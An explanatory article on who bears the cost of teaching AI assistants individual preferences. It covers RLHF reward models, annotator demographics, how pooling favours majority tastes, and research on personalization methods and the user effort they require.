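# Who bears the cost of teaching AI systems individual preferences

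## What does it take to teach an AI system a preference, and what happens if nobody does?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often have no information about the person making a request. They use their training to fill in whatever the request leaves open. A system's behaviour towards a user it has no information about is its population default, and changing that behaviour to suit one user is personalization. The teaching cost is the time, effort, skill, disclosure and money it takes a user to get a system to follow their preferences. People differ greatly in how much of each they can provide, so the same software can fit one person well and another badly.

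Two tenants might each ask an AI system to "write to my landlord about the broken heating". Ruth has already phoned her landlord twice, and the cold makes her lung condition worse. She wants four lines with a deadline and no pleasantries. Daniel gets on with his landlord and needs the lease renewed in spring because his visa application depends on a fixed address. He wants a longer, warmer letter that asks rather than demands. The request mentions none of this, so the system has to choose the tone, length and degree of deference, as well as smaller details such as whether to set a date, whether to mention the law and how to address the landlord. Because the requests are identical, the letters will be too, apart from random variation. A polite, mildly firm letter of medium length would be too long and soft for Ruth and too short and firm for Daniel.

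Some default is unavoidable, because the letter has to have some tone. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) puts as many default instructions as it can at a level that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If Ruth mentioned her two phone calls, they might override the default tone in the same way. Otherwise she gets the default manner, which OpenAI describes, at least for conversation, as warm, empathetic and helpful. If that manner carries over into the letters, the default is closer to what Daniel wants than to what Ruth wants.

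### How a default comes about

An assistant begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and can continue a letter in almost any register in that text. It learns to favour one register afterwards, from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have added a lot to the method since, but its outline is still the one to know.

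OpenAI hired 40 contractors as annotators, people who judge a model's answers so that developers can train it on the judgments. They first wrote model answers, which the system learned to imitate. Then they ranked several answers to the same prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. On these the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score *r*, chosen so that

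P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds. In the last step the researchers trained the assistant towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Nothing in the formula refers to the person who asked. An annotator comparing two letters to a landlord sees the prompt but has to guess about the tenant who wrote it. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points to a passage in which Ouyang and colleagues concede that the annotators could misjudge what the prompt writers meant, because the annotators had not written the prompts themselves.

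Suppose now that seven annotators in ten prefer the soft letter. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the target of ordinary training as an average over users:

π_s(y | c) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c)].

In words, the probability of answer *y* in context *c* is the mean of the probabilities that each user *u* would want. A system that reproduced this average faithfully would give Ruth the firm letter she wants three times in ten. Training towards a high score tends to make firm letters rarer than that, because the soft letter always scores higher. The more strongly the system is trained this way, the rarer they become, so a minority taste that is common among annotators can still almost vanish from the default. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, which slows this down.

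### How a user can change the result

The quickest way to teach an AI system a preference is to state it in the prompt. Ruth adds "four lines, firm, he has until Friday". If the draft is still too polite, she replies with a correction. Both methods work because the system feeds the earlier conversation back into the model at every turn, and both normally stop working when the conversation ends. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), compares this short-term store to sticky notes. When Ruth opens a new conversation in February about the damp, she has to state her preferences again unless some longer-lasting feature has recorded them.

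Saved instructions are one such feature. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the user opens the settings, chooses Personalization, turns customization on and types into a box. The text then applies to every chat until the user changes it. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends using the box for stable preferences, such as role, tone and format, and the prompt for the task at hand. Ruth wants to be curt with her landlord, but an account-wide instruction to be curt would also apply to her note to a bereaved friend. She can write a conditional rule, which takes more thought, or use instructions with a narrower scope, such as the project-specific ones that Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes alongside account-wide ones.

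Memory requires less writing from the user. The system keeps details from earlier conversations and uses them later, sometimes because the user typed "remember this" and sometimes unprompted. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that when a user corrects a remembered topic, the correction applies to all later conversations. Users therefore spend less effort stating their preferences, but they have to check what the system has stored. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary a user can inspect may omit details, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. If the system stores the note "prefers a confrontational tone" because of Ruth's one angry letter, she has to find the note before she can remove it.

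Rating an answer takes a click or the drag of a slider, but a developer has to train the model on those ratings before they can change it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what that training achieves. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, adjusting its internal weights, on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot answers in 2023. One version learned a separate code for each rater; another learned from everyone's ratings pooled. Two years later, 530 of the raters returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned versions, the model as Meta had released it, and a version that had only a description of the user in its prompt. Both fine-tuned versions beat the other two. The individual codes added very little to what pooling had already achieved, so a rater in this experiment was mostly improving a default shared by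 everyone. Some of the gain may reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares in a short test, since the fine-tuned models had also become wordier and more flattering.

A user can also fine-tune a model by assembling examples of the answers they want and paying for the training. Sampson and Bogen note that organizations mostly use fine-tuning to fit a model to a field or a group of customers, seldom to one person. Fine-tuning a rented model lasts only as long as the provider supports it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. Somebody with the skill and the hardware can still tune a model whose weights are free to download, as the *PRISM-X* team did, but few ordinary users will.

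### What the teaching costs

Scholars of public administration have studied a similar problem for years: why people who are entitled to a benefit so often fail to get it. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into learning, psychological and compliance costs, and *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) keeps the same division. These categories also fit AI assistants well, although users have no legal entitlement to a letter written the way they want.

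Learning costs are the effort of finding out what exists and what it requires. Daniel has to know that he can ask for a different tone, and that he can make the change last through a settings menu. He also needs some idea of what a better letter would contain. People often lack this kind of knowledge even when a lot of money is at stake. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys in which 43% of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large American benefit for low earners, had never heard of it.

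Compliance costs are the time and effort of doing what the process demands. For the letter, that means typing the background, reading the draft, objecting to the third paragraph and reading it again. They also include money, though a single letter requires none because a free plan accepts a detailed prompt. A subscription mainly helps preferences carry over from one chat to the next. ChatGPT's free users can save up to 1,500 characters of instructions, and subscribers on the Plus plan or higher can save up to 5,000. Only paying Claude users can ask it to search their past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

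The psychological costs are stress, stigma and a loss of autonomy, and they come from disclosure. Daniel could just write "be deferential", but if he explains about the visa, the system can also leave out an otherwise helpful sentence about calling in the council's inspectors, which he would never have thought to forbid. Giving the reason is more useful than giving an instruction, but it reveals more about him. Anthropic's safeguards show how hard it is to reduce this cost without adding another. Claude's memory leaves out health by default, though Ruth can choose to include it. It never stores immigration status, even at the user's request. This protects Daniel from a record he might regret, but he has to explain his situation again in every new conversation where the visa matters.

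Skill with words does not fit neatly under any of the three headings because it mainly determines how large the other costs are. A fluent writer gets the letter right with one added line, while somebody who can recognise the wrong tone but cannot name it may go through five drafts and then send the sixth because they are tired.

Research on public benefits gives some reason to take small efforts seriously, even the perhaps twenty seconds needed to add one line of instruction. Moynihan and colleagues note that people overvalue the arrangement they already have and put off effort whose reward comes later. Saving an instruction takes that kind of effort. When the American tax authority sent reminders to people who appeared eligible for the tax credit but had not claimed it, take-up among them rose by 41%. This evidence concerns cash benefits, though, and a tenant who sends the default letter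 may simply think it good enough.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also suggests that teaching a chatbot more about its user can bring little benefit. In the study, 992 people first filled in a survey about their personality, habits and life events, which took a median of 26 minutes, and then sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot received a summary of the answers for one group, had a memory of the earlier sessions for another, and had neither for the rest. Repeated use affected how useful and competent the chatbot seemed more than personalization did. Participants earned $20 an hour, or nearly $9 for a 26-minute survey, but an ordinary user would have done it unpaid. The study measured impressions of advice, and the survey covered who people were more than how they wanted the chatbot to answer. One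 well-chosen sentence about tone might have helped more than the survey, but the study did not test this.

### Who can pay

So far users have done nearly all the work of teaching AI systems their own preferences, but three other parties could share it. Other users contribute when a developer pools their data. OpenAI may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, and in *PRISM-X* most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings of 1,500 people. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues warned that personalization would shift the work of giving feedback from paid crowdworkers to unpaid users. They were most worried about minority communities, who might have to put in the most effort to make a system usable for themselves while the company took the profit.

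The provider pays when it hires annotators, builds a memory feature or runs a longer prompt. In *PRISM-X*, the version with a description of the user in its prompt used 38 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, as the fine-tuned versions. Providers can absorb such costs or pass them on. Anthropic first offered Claude's memory only to subscribers and opened it to free users some months later, as TechRadar's *Claude just got a vital free upgrade* reported.

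The public pays through taxes for things like a library class on using chatbots, an advice office that rewrites Daniel's letter with him, or research. Several of the *PRISM-X* researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the team has released its data for anyone to use.

If none of these pays enough, the user gets the default. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model the choice mathematically. Each user decides how much to tell the system so as to minimize

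cost of communicating + remaining misfit of the output,

or does the task alone at a fixed cost. People with common tastes tell it nothing and accept a small misfit. People with less common tastes explain themselves, and those with the most unusual tastes give up on the system and do the work by hand. The output ends up furthest from what the user wanted for people in between, whose tastes are unusual enough for the default to miss but not unusual enough to make leaving worthwhile.

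These results depend on differences in taste, and the model assumes that users already know how to do the task themselves. Neither condition holds for every tenant. Two tenants' preferences can be equally far from the default, but one may find hers much harder to explain because she is writing in her third language or has never heard of the settings menu. If she could not have written a formal letter unaided, she also cannot stop using the system, so she sends what it gives her. This leaves open who ends up with the default when correcting it takes more effort for some people than for others, and how badly it fits them.

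## Whose preferences are in the default?

How well the default letter suits Ruth or Daniel depends partly on whose judgments trained the system. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used roughly 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of those 19, about 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Around three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors worked almost entirely in English. Ouyang and colleagues used software that classified about 96% of the prompts as English, and they suspected the true share was higher.

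Two years earlier, OpenAI had trained a summarizing model with annotators who were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The people whose preferences shape a default can therefore differ quite a bit between projects, even within one company.

OpenAI picked the InstructGPT contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked sample answers, and the company looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' rankings. Those hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so the data usually recorded one person's view even where a colleague would have chosen differently. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, use the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for this kind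 of arrangement, in which typically fewer than 100 people give the feedback, under guidelines that a few developers wrote.

Less is public about the assistants that followed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values the method transmits, noted that OpenAI disclosed few details and relied on the InstructGPT paper for particulars. In March 2026, the OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that such training uses millions of human judgments. They warned that reward models can pick up labelling artifacts and unintended biases from data this large and mixed. The number of judgments doesn't show how many people made them, where those people live or what instructions they followed.

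More disclosure would not always reveal whose preferences are in the data. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, have released its preference data, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents how they produced the scores. Another language model, Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored more than six million answers on four aspects of quality. The four scores were so strongly correlated that they nearly measured a single quality. Because no human annotator scored the answers, there is no age or nationality to report, and the preferences in the data come from Qwen's own training.

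### Asking more people

Several projects have tried to collect judgments from a wider public, including the one that produced the ratings behind the PRISM-X experiment. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. Participants first described how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics they chose, rating each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Most agreed that answers should be factual and fluent. They differed widely on how much it mattered that a model was aligned with their values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

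PRISM also tested directly whether it matters who gets asked. The researchers drew small panels from the data, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. Panels of American men tended to pick models that suited the wider American sample less well than a representative panel's choice did. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as representative panels' choices did, but suited non-white participants worse, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

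Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how their preferences differed. An older public dataset from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, all in English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vast majority of alignment datasets as English.

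Zhang and colleagues changed the answers on offer as well as the people judging them. However varied the annotators are, they can only teach a model a preference that at least one of the answers satisfies. Suppose somebody writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model drafts four secular replies, a religious annotator can only choose the least unsuitable, and the data won't show that they wanted a religious one. To test how serious this problem is, the researchers had an AI judge stand in for annotators who consistently favoured one kind of value, and trained two Llama models on its choices. Fine-tuning with the original PRISM answers barely changed the models. When the answers came from a prompt that asked for four responses representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the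 originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

OpenAI has asked the public about its written rules, the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contentious prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

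That 80% needs careful interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had itself learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Participants also never saw the Spec or the amendments that OpenAI derived from their rankings. The company treated the rankings as advice, adopting some amendments, deferring others and setting some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers weighed risks that a person ranking four answers would not have considered, such as mass political manipulation.

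### How pooling produces a majority answer

Take again the panel in which 70% prefer the soft letter, A, to the firm one, B. The reward model's formula for turning a gap between two scores into a probability is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Written out, its function is σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). The scores fit the data best when σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) equals 0.7, which gives

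*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn and chose the soft letter seven times in ten. The formula gives the same result for a divided population as for one hesitant person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person the scores describe a "mythical" user.

A system that always gives the top-scoring answer sends everyone the soft letter. As long as tastes hold steady, it fails the same 30% of tenants, including Ruth, every time. If it instead made random mistakes in 30% of its letters, every tenant would sometimes get the wrong letter, even Daniel, who now always gets the right one.

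The penalty for drifting from the earlier model reduces this effect. If both letters were equally likely before training, the mathematically ideal result of penalized training makes the soft letter (7/3)^(1/λ) times as likely as the firm one, where λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 1, the split stays at 70/30. At λ = 0.1, the odds against the firm letter are nearly 4,800 to one. Ouyang and colleagues set the weight at 0.02, which would make the odds astronomical. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so firm letters do not become that rare, but the penalty must be heavy to preserve a minority preference of this size.

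Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose tenants rate their satisfaction with each letter from 0 to 1. The 70% rate the soft letter 0.6 and the firm one 0.5, while the 30% rate the soft letter 0 and the firm one 1. The soft letter then averages 0.42 and the firm letter 0.65. By this measure the firm letter is the better default, although most tenants would vote against it.

Whether training picks the firm letter depends on how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user prefers one answer to another with probability σ(β × the difference in satisfaction), so a higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, the 70% who slightly prefer the soft letter pick it only 62% of the time, while the 30% who strongly prefer the firm one pick it 99% of the time. The firm letter wins 56% of all comparisons, so training correctly picks it. At β = 50, even a faint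 preference nearly always decides the choice, so the soft letter wins almost 70% of comparisons and training wrongly picks it. Slightly inconsistent choices therefore reveal more about how strongly people feel than fully consistent ones do.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, which is the best average satisfaction any single policy could achieve divided by the average that training delivers. In the example at β = 50 it is 0.65/0.42, or about 1.5. When each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

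(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this comes to about 2.5, so any method a developer uses will give some population only about 40% of the satisfaction that was possible. Standard reward-model training has a worse guarantee. Its worst case is at least roughly twice as bad when β is large and there is no penalty for drift. Adding the penalty makes the worst case grow exponentially with β, and it can have no limit if the developer picks the comparison pairs in certain ways. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee.

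These are worst cases over all possible populations, and distortion may be lower in real ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, applied Nash learning to people's ratings of four coffees and found an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that accounts for users' groups reduced this to 1.08. But people probably disagree less strongly about coffee than about religion, and a prompt has far more than four possible answers.

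Pooling does much less harm where people mostly want the same thing, as they often seemed to in the PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues. But the most popular option can still fall short of a majority. When Americans in the original PRISM study saw answers from several models, the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time, so a developer who shipped it would have passed over their first choice more often than not.

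### What the models' answers look like

Researchers can also start from a model's answers and ask whose views they resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' by about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The gap persisted when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Models trained on human feedback had also moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans.

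*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) similarly compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey results across countries. All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the three newest models to answer as somebody from a named country, a method called cultural prompting, brought their answers closer to local survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it did not help or made the match worse.

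Survey questions are an artificial test because people rarely ask them of a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues used everyday requests instead, such as help with writing or travel plans. They had about 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers written to express different values, then placed each person on two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from worldwide surveys. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country spread across the whole map formed by the two scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the map. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of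 the people's scores.

The audit relies on an AI judge, which agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, and on two scales that cannot capture everything people value. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for the assistants of late 2026. Still, the studies used quite different methods, and all three found defaults that match some people better than others.

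Cultural prompting mainly shifts the work of fixing this difference to the user. When someone asked OpenAI's WebGPT, an early system that searched the web, what a wedding looks like, it put Western and American customs first. A user in Ohio could use that answer as it was, but a user in Dhaka had the small extra task of noticing what was missing, guessing that naming Bangladesh would help, and typing it in, or saving it as an instruction if the product allowed that.

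The second user gets a different average in return. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each of their five countries, so an unreligious Indian who tells a model that she lives in India may move the answer away from what she wants. Their remedy is to ask for several answers with diverse values, which avoids guessing a user's values from her country. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that stressed survival. A request for diversity that named neither value raised these shares to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such answers already. A user who tries this has to read four drafts instead of one, which is manageable for a letter but tiresome by the tenth request of the day.

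### How far the annotators explain the default

Annotators' nationality seems to be a poor guide to a model's leanings. More than two-fifths of the annotators who answered InstructGPT's survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and both countries lie towards the traditional end of the Inglehart-Welzel map, yet OpenAI's models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The comparison is loose, since only 19 people answered and later models had other annotators. Education may be a better guide. Most of the InstructGPT annotators had degrees, and Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback training moved models towards the opinions of well-educated people.

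Ouyang and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting their annotators into five groups, training a reward model on four of them, and having it predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it was trained on. Swapping one of these annotators for another would therefore have changed little. But OpenAI had selected all of them for agreeing with its researchers, so the result does not show that annotators in general are interchangeable.

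The instructions given to annotators also shape the default. OpenAI told its annotators, as a rule of thumb for borderline cases in the final evaluations, to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. A panel that follows this rule may well favour the polite letter over Ruth's, whatever its members would have sent to their own landlords. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. They also acknowledged that the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

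Some of the default comes from the text a model is trained on before annotators rate its answers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that certain models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. The most likely reason is that Hindi and English texts express different values, although limited feedback training in Hindi could have the same effect. A shared source also explains the similarity of the 21 models in English better than 21 separate teams of annotators who happened to have the same tastes. The developers could have used much the same web text, written similar guidelines or trained their models on one another's outputs, and the audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

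Company policy also shapes the default. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet follow the Spec completely. When Ruth's letter comes out too soft, she can't tell whether the cause is the annotators' taste, a sentence in the rules, or the model's failure to follow the rules.

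The choice of annotators still matters, since in PRISM changing the panel changed which model was picked and who benefited. But even a developer who recruited a perfectly balanced panel would have to decide what to do when its members disagreed. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a model's principles. Principles that most participants chose would govern every conversation, including those with people who had voted against them.

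OpenAI's follow-up to its public consultation is a detailed example of this. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that do not conflict. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary, and at least one wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter list includes a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their participant pool.

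They also checked how well the criteria predicted people's rankings of new answers. The shorter list matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, and an individual's choices in a little over 60%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

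## How much must one person teach before the system fits them?

When Ruth makes her first request, the system has none of her earlier choices to learn from, which researchers call the cold-start problem. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this problem is hard because a person could care about a vast number of things, actually cares about a few, and rarely names them at the start. The system can collect preference pairs from Ruth until it predicts her choices well. How many it needs depends on how much it can use what it learned from other people, and so on how closely she resembles them.

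### Three ways to learn one person's preferences

A developer could train a separate reward model for each user on that user's preference pairs alone. The model would reflect only that user's taste, but the user would have to supply every example. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) say in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this typically takes thousands of pairs. If reading two answers and choosing one takes a minute, 1,000 pairs would take nearly 17 hours.

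Their alternative, reward factorization, assumes that people's preferences differ in only a few ways. A shared model scores each answer as a weighted sum:

*r*_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y).

Here *r*_i is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* for user *i*. Each φ measures the answer on one factor, and each λ is the weight this user puts on that factor. The factors are the same for everyone, so a new user only has to reveal their weights.

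Suppose there are two factors, brevity and firmness. Ruth's ideal letter scores +1 on both and Daniel's scores −1 on both. If Ruth's weights are 0.5 for brevity and 1 for firmness, her letter gets 1.5 and Daniel's gets −1.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 95% chance that she picks her own. If Daniel's weights are both −0.5, he has a 12% chance of picking Ruth's letter.

A user reveals their weights by choosing between two answers 10 to 20 times. After each choice, the system shows the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. In simulations, 15 pairs selected this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Training finds the factors, so nobody has to name them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label some, it suggested "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". More factors describe a person in finer detail, but each one adds a weight that takes evidence to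 estimate. With 40 answers per user, using more than six factors added little.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the weights. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them, and they preferred the adapted one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). About 15 minutes of work therefore produced a noticeable improvement. But the factors came from language models that role-played users with simple tastes, such as a liking for long or short answers, so the weights could not represent preferences outside those factors.

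Choosing between answers can also work better than describing preferences. In a simulation based on the PRISM data, an AI judge preferred answers adapted from five choices over the default answers 77% of the time. Answers that followed the instructions PRISM participants had written for themselves won 62% of the time. If this holds for real users, it would help people who can recognise the right letter but struggle to say what makes it right.

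Meta-learning trains a model to adapt from few examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply it to a weighted sum with just two factors. Their training treats each past user as if they were new. It starts from common weights *w*_0 and adjusts them using a tenth of that user's pairs:

*w*_u = *w*_0 − α∇L_u(*w*_0).

L_u measures how badly the weights predict the user's choices, ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The training procedure then tests the adjusted weights on the user's other pairs and moves *w*_0 so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Repeating this over many users produces a starting point from which one step greatly reduces the error.

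### Half an hour or five hours

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets. One contains human judgments of Reddit summaries, from which the researchers took the five most prolific annotators. At least one of these annotators dissents on 49% of pairs. The other two datasets are synthetic. P-SOUPS has six users with opposing tastes in expertise, detail and style, and at least one dissents on every pair. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models as its users, and at least one dissents on 87% of pairs.

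Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. On the Reddit summaries, nearly every method did about as well as a standard reward model. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by up to 36%. A shared model with a learned vector for each user was the most accurate, beating separate models by up to 6%. A method that looked up three similar past choices and put them in the prompt did little better than guessing, perhaps because the underlying 2023 model, Llama 2, was too small to use them. Another method, which put the user's ID in the prompt, failed to learn the conflicting tastes in P-SOUPS.

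Dong and colleagues count somebody as a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than half the time. Only one user met this definition, a reward model in Personal-LLM that agreed with the majority on 33% of pairs. Their findings for five of the methods were:

| Method | How it uses a person's choices | Adapts to new users from few pairs | Serves the minority user |
|---|---|---|---|
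| Standard reward model | Pools them and ignores who chose | No | No |
| Individual reward model | Trains one model per user | No | Yes |
| Personalized reward model | Learns a vector for each user within a shared model | No | Partly |
| Variational preference learning | Works out a vector from the user's pairs | Yes | No |
| Group preference optimization | Uses meta-learning to predict from a few pairs | Yes | No |

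The methods that learned quickly failed the minority user, and the only method that served that user well needed a lot of data. This would be expected if quick learning depends on new users resembling earlier ones, though a single simulated user is weak evidence.

Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs for new users. At a minute per pair, these would take half an hour, an hour and 40 minutes, or five hours. At the $20 an hour that Google DeepMind paid participants in its relationship-advice study, 300 pairs would cost $100. With somewhere between 30 and 300 pairs, group preference optimization came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on the full data. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was hardly better than using the standard model, but there were so few existing users that even the most similar one may not have been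 very similar.

Fitting a reward model to one person can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. The researchers took a model that already did well on both, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and ran it on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Fine-tuning on the Reddit choices changed little. On the two synthetic datasets, where personalization could help most, safety and reasoning scores fell substantially, by up to 20%. A user could spend five hours teaching a system to be curt and end up with one that is worse at rejecting dangerous or illogical answers.

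### Does pooling help atypical users?

Other people's choices give a new user a head start only if they point the right way. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let +1 stand for a taste for firm letters and −1 for a taste for soft ones, and suppose that earlier users average −1. The system begins with that average, treats it as worth 20 examples, and combines it with *n* examples from the new user:

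estimate = (*n* × the user's own taste − 20) / (*n* + 20).

Daniel's taste is −1, so the system's estimate is right before he has done anything. Ruth's is +1. After ten examples, the system's estimate for her is −0.33 and she still gets soft letters. The estimate reaches zero after 20 examples and 0.5 after 60, which take her an hour. Starting from other people's tastes saves Daniel all of his work but triples Ruth's, because she would have reached 0.5 in 20 minutes if the system had started at a neutral zero with the same weight of 20 examples.

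Ruth can still benefit from borrowed factors, since the system doesn't have to learn from her what firmness is. But earlier users must have made choices that revealed it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this for a fixed group of users who keep returning. Together, their weights must cover every direction of preference that could change which answer is best. If everyone who liked short letters also liked firm ones, the data would not separate brevity from firmness, and somebody who wanted a short, warm letter could get the wrong one. Adding more people with the same tastes would not fix this. A simple learner's total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs if the condition holds, but otherwise grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

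*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people with rare tastes lose, using simulated users who each supplied 20 training pairs. The first test had 100 users built with a method from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which scores answers with a weighted average of ten reward models. Under *PAFO*'s settings, almost every user follows just one of the ten models. The minority was the 15% of users whose choices the others shared least. The second test had 500 users with five tastes in style: 60% liked academic answers, 25% liked business ones, and three other styles had 5% each. The 300 users who liked academic answers therefore supplied 6,000 pairs, while the 25 users who liked each of the rarest styles supplied 500.

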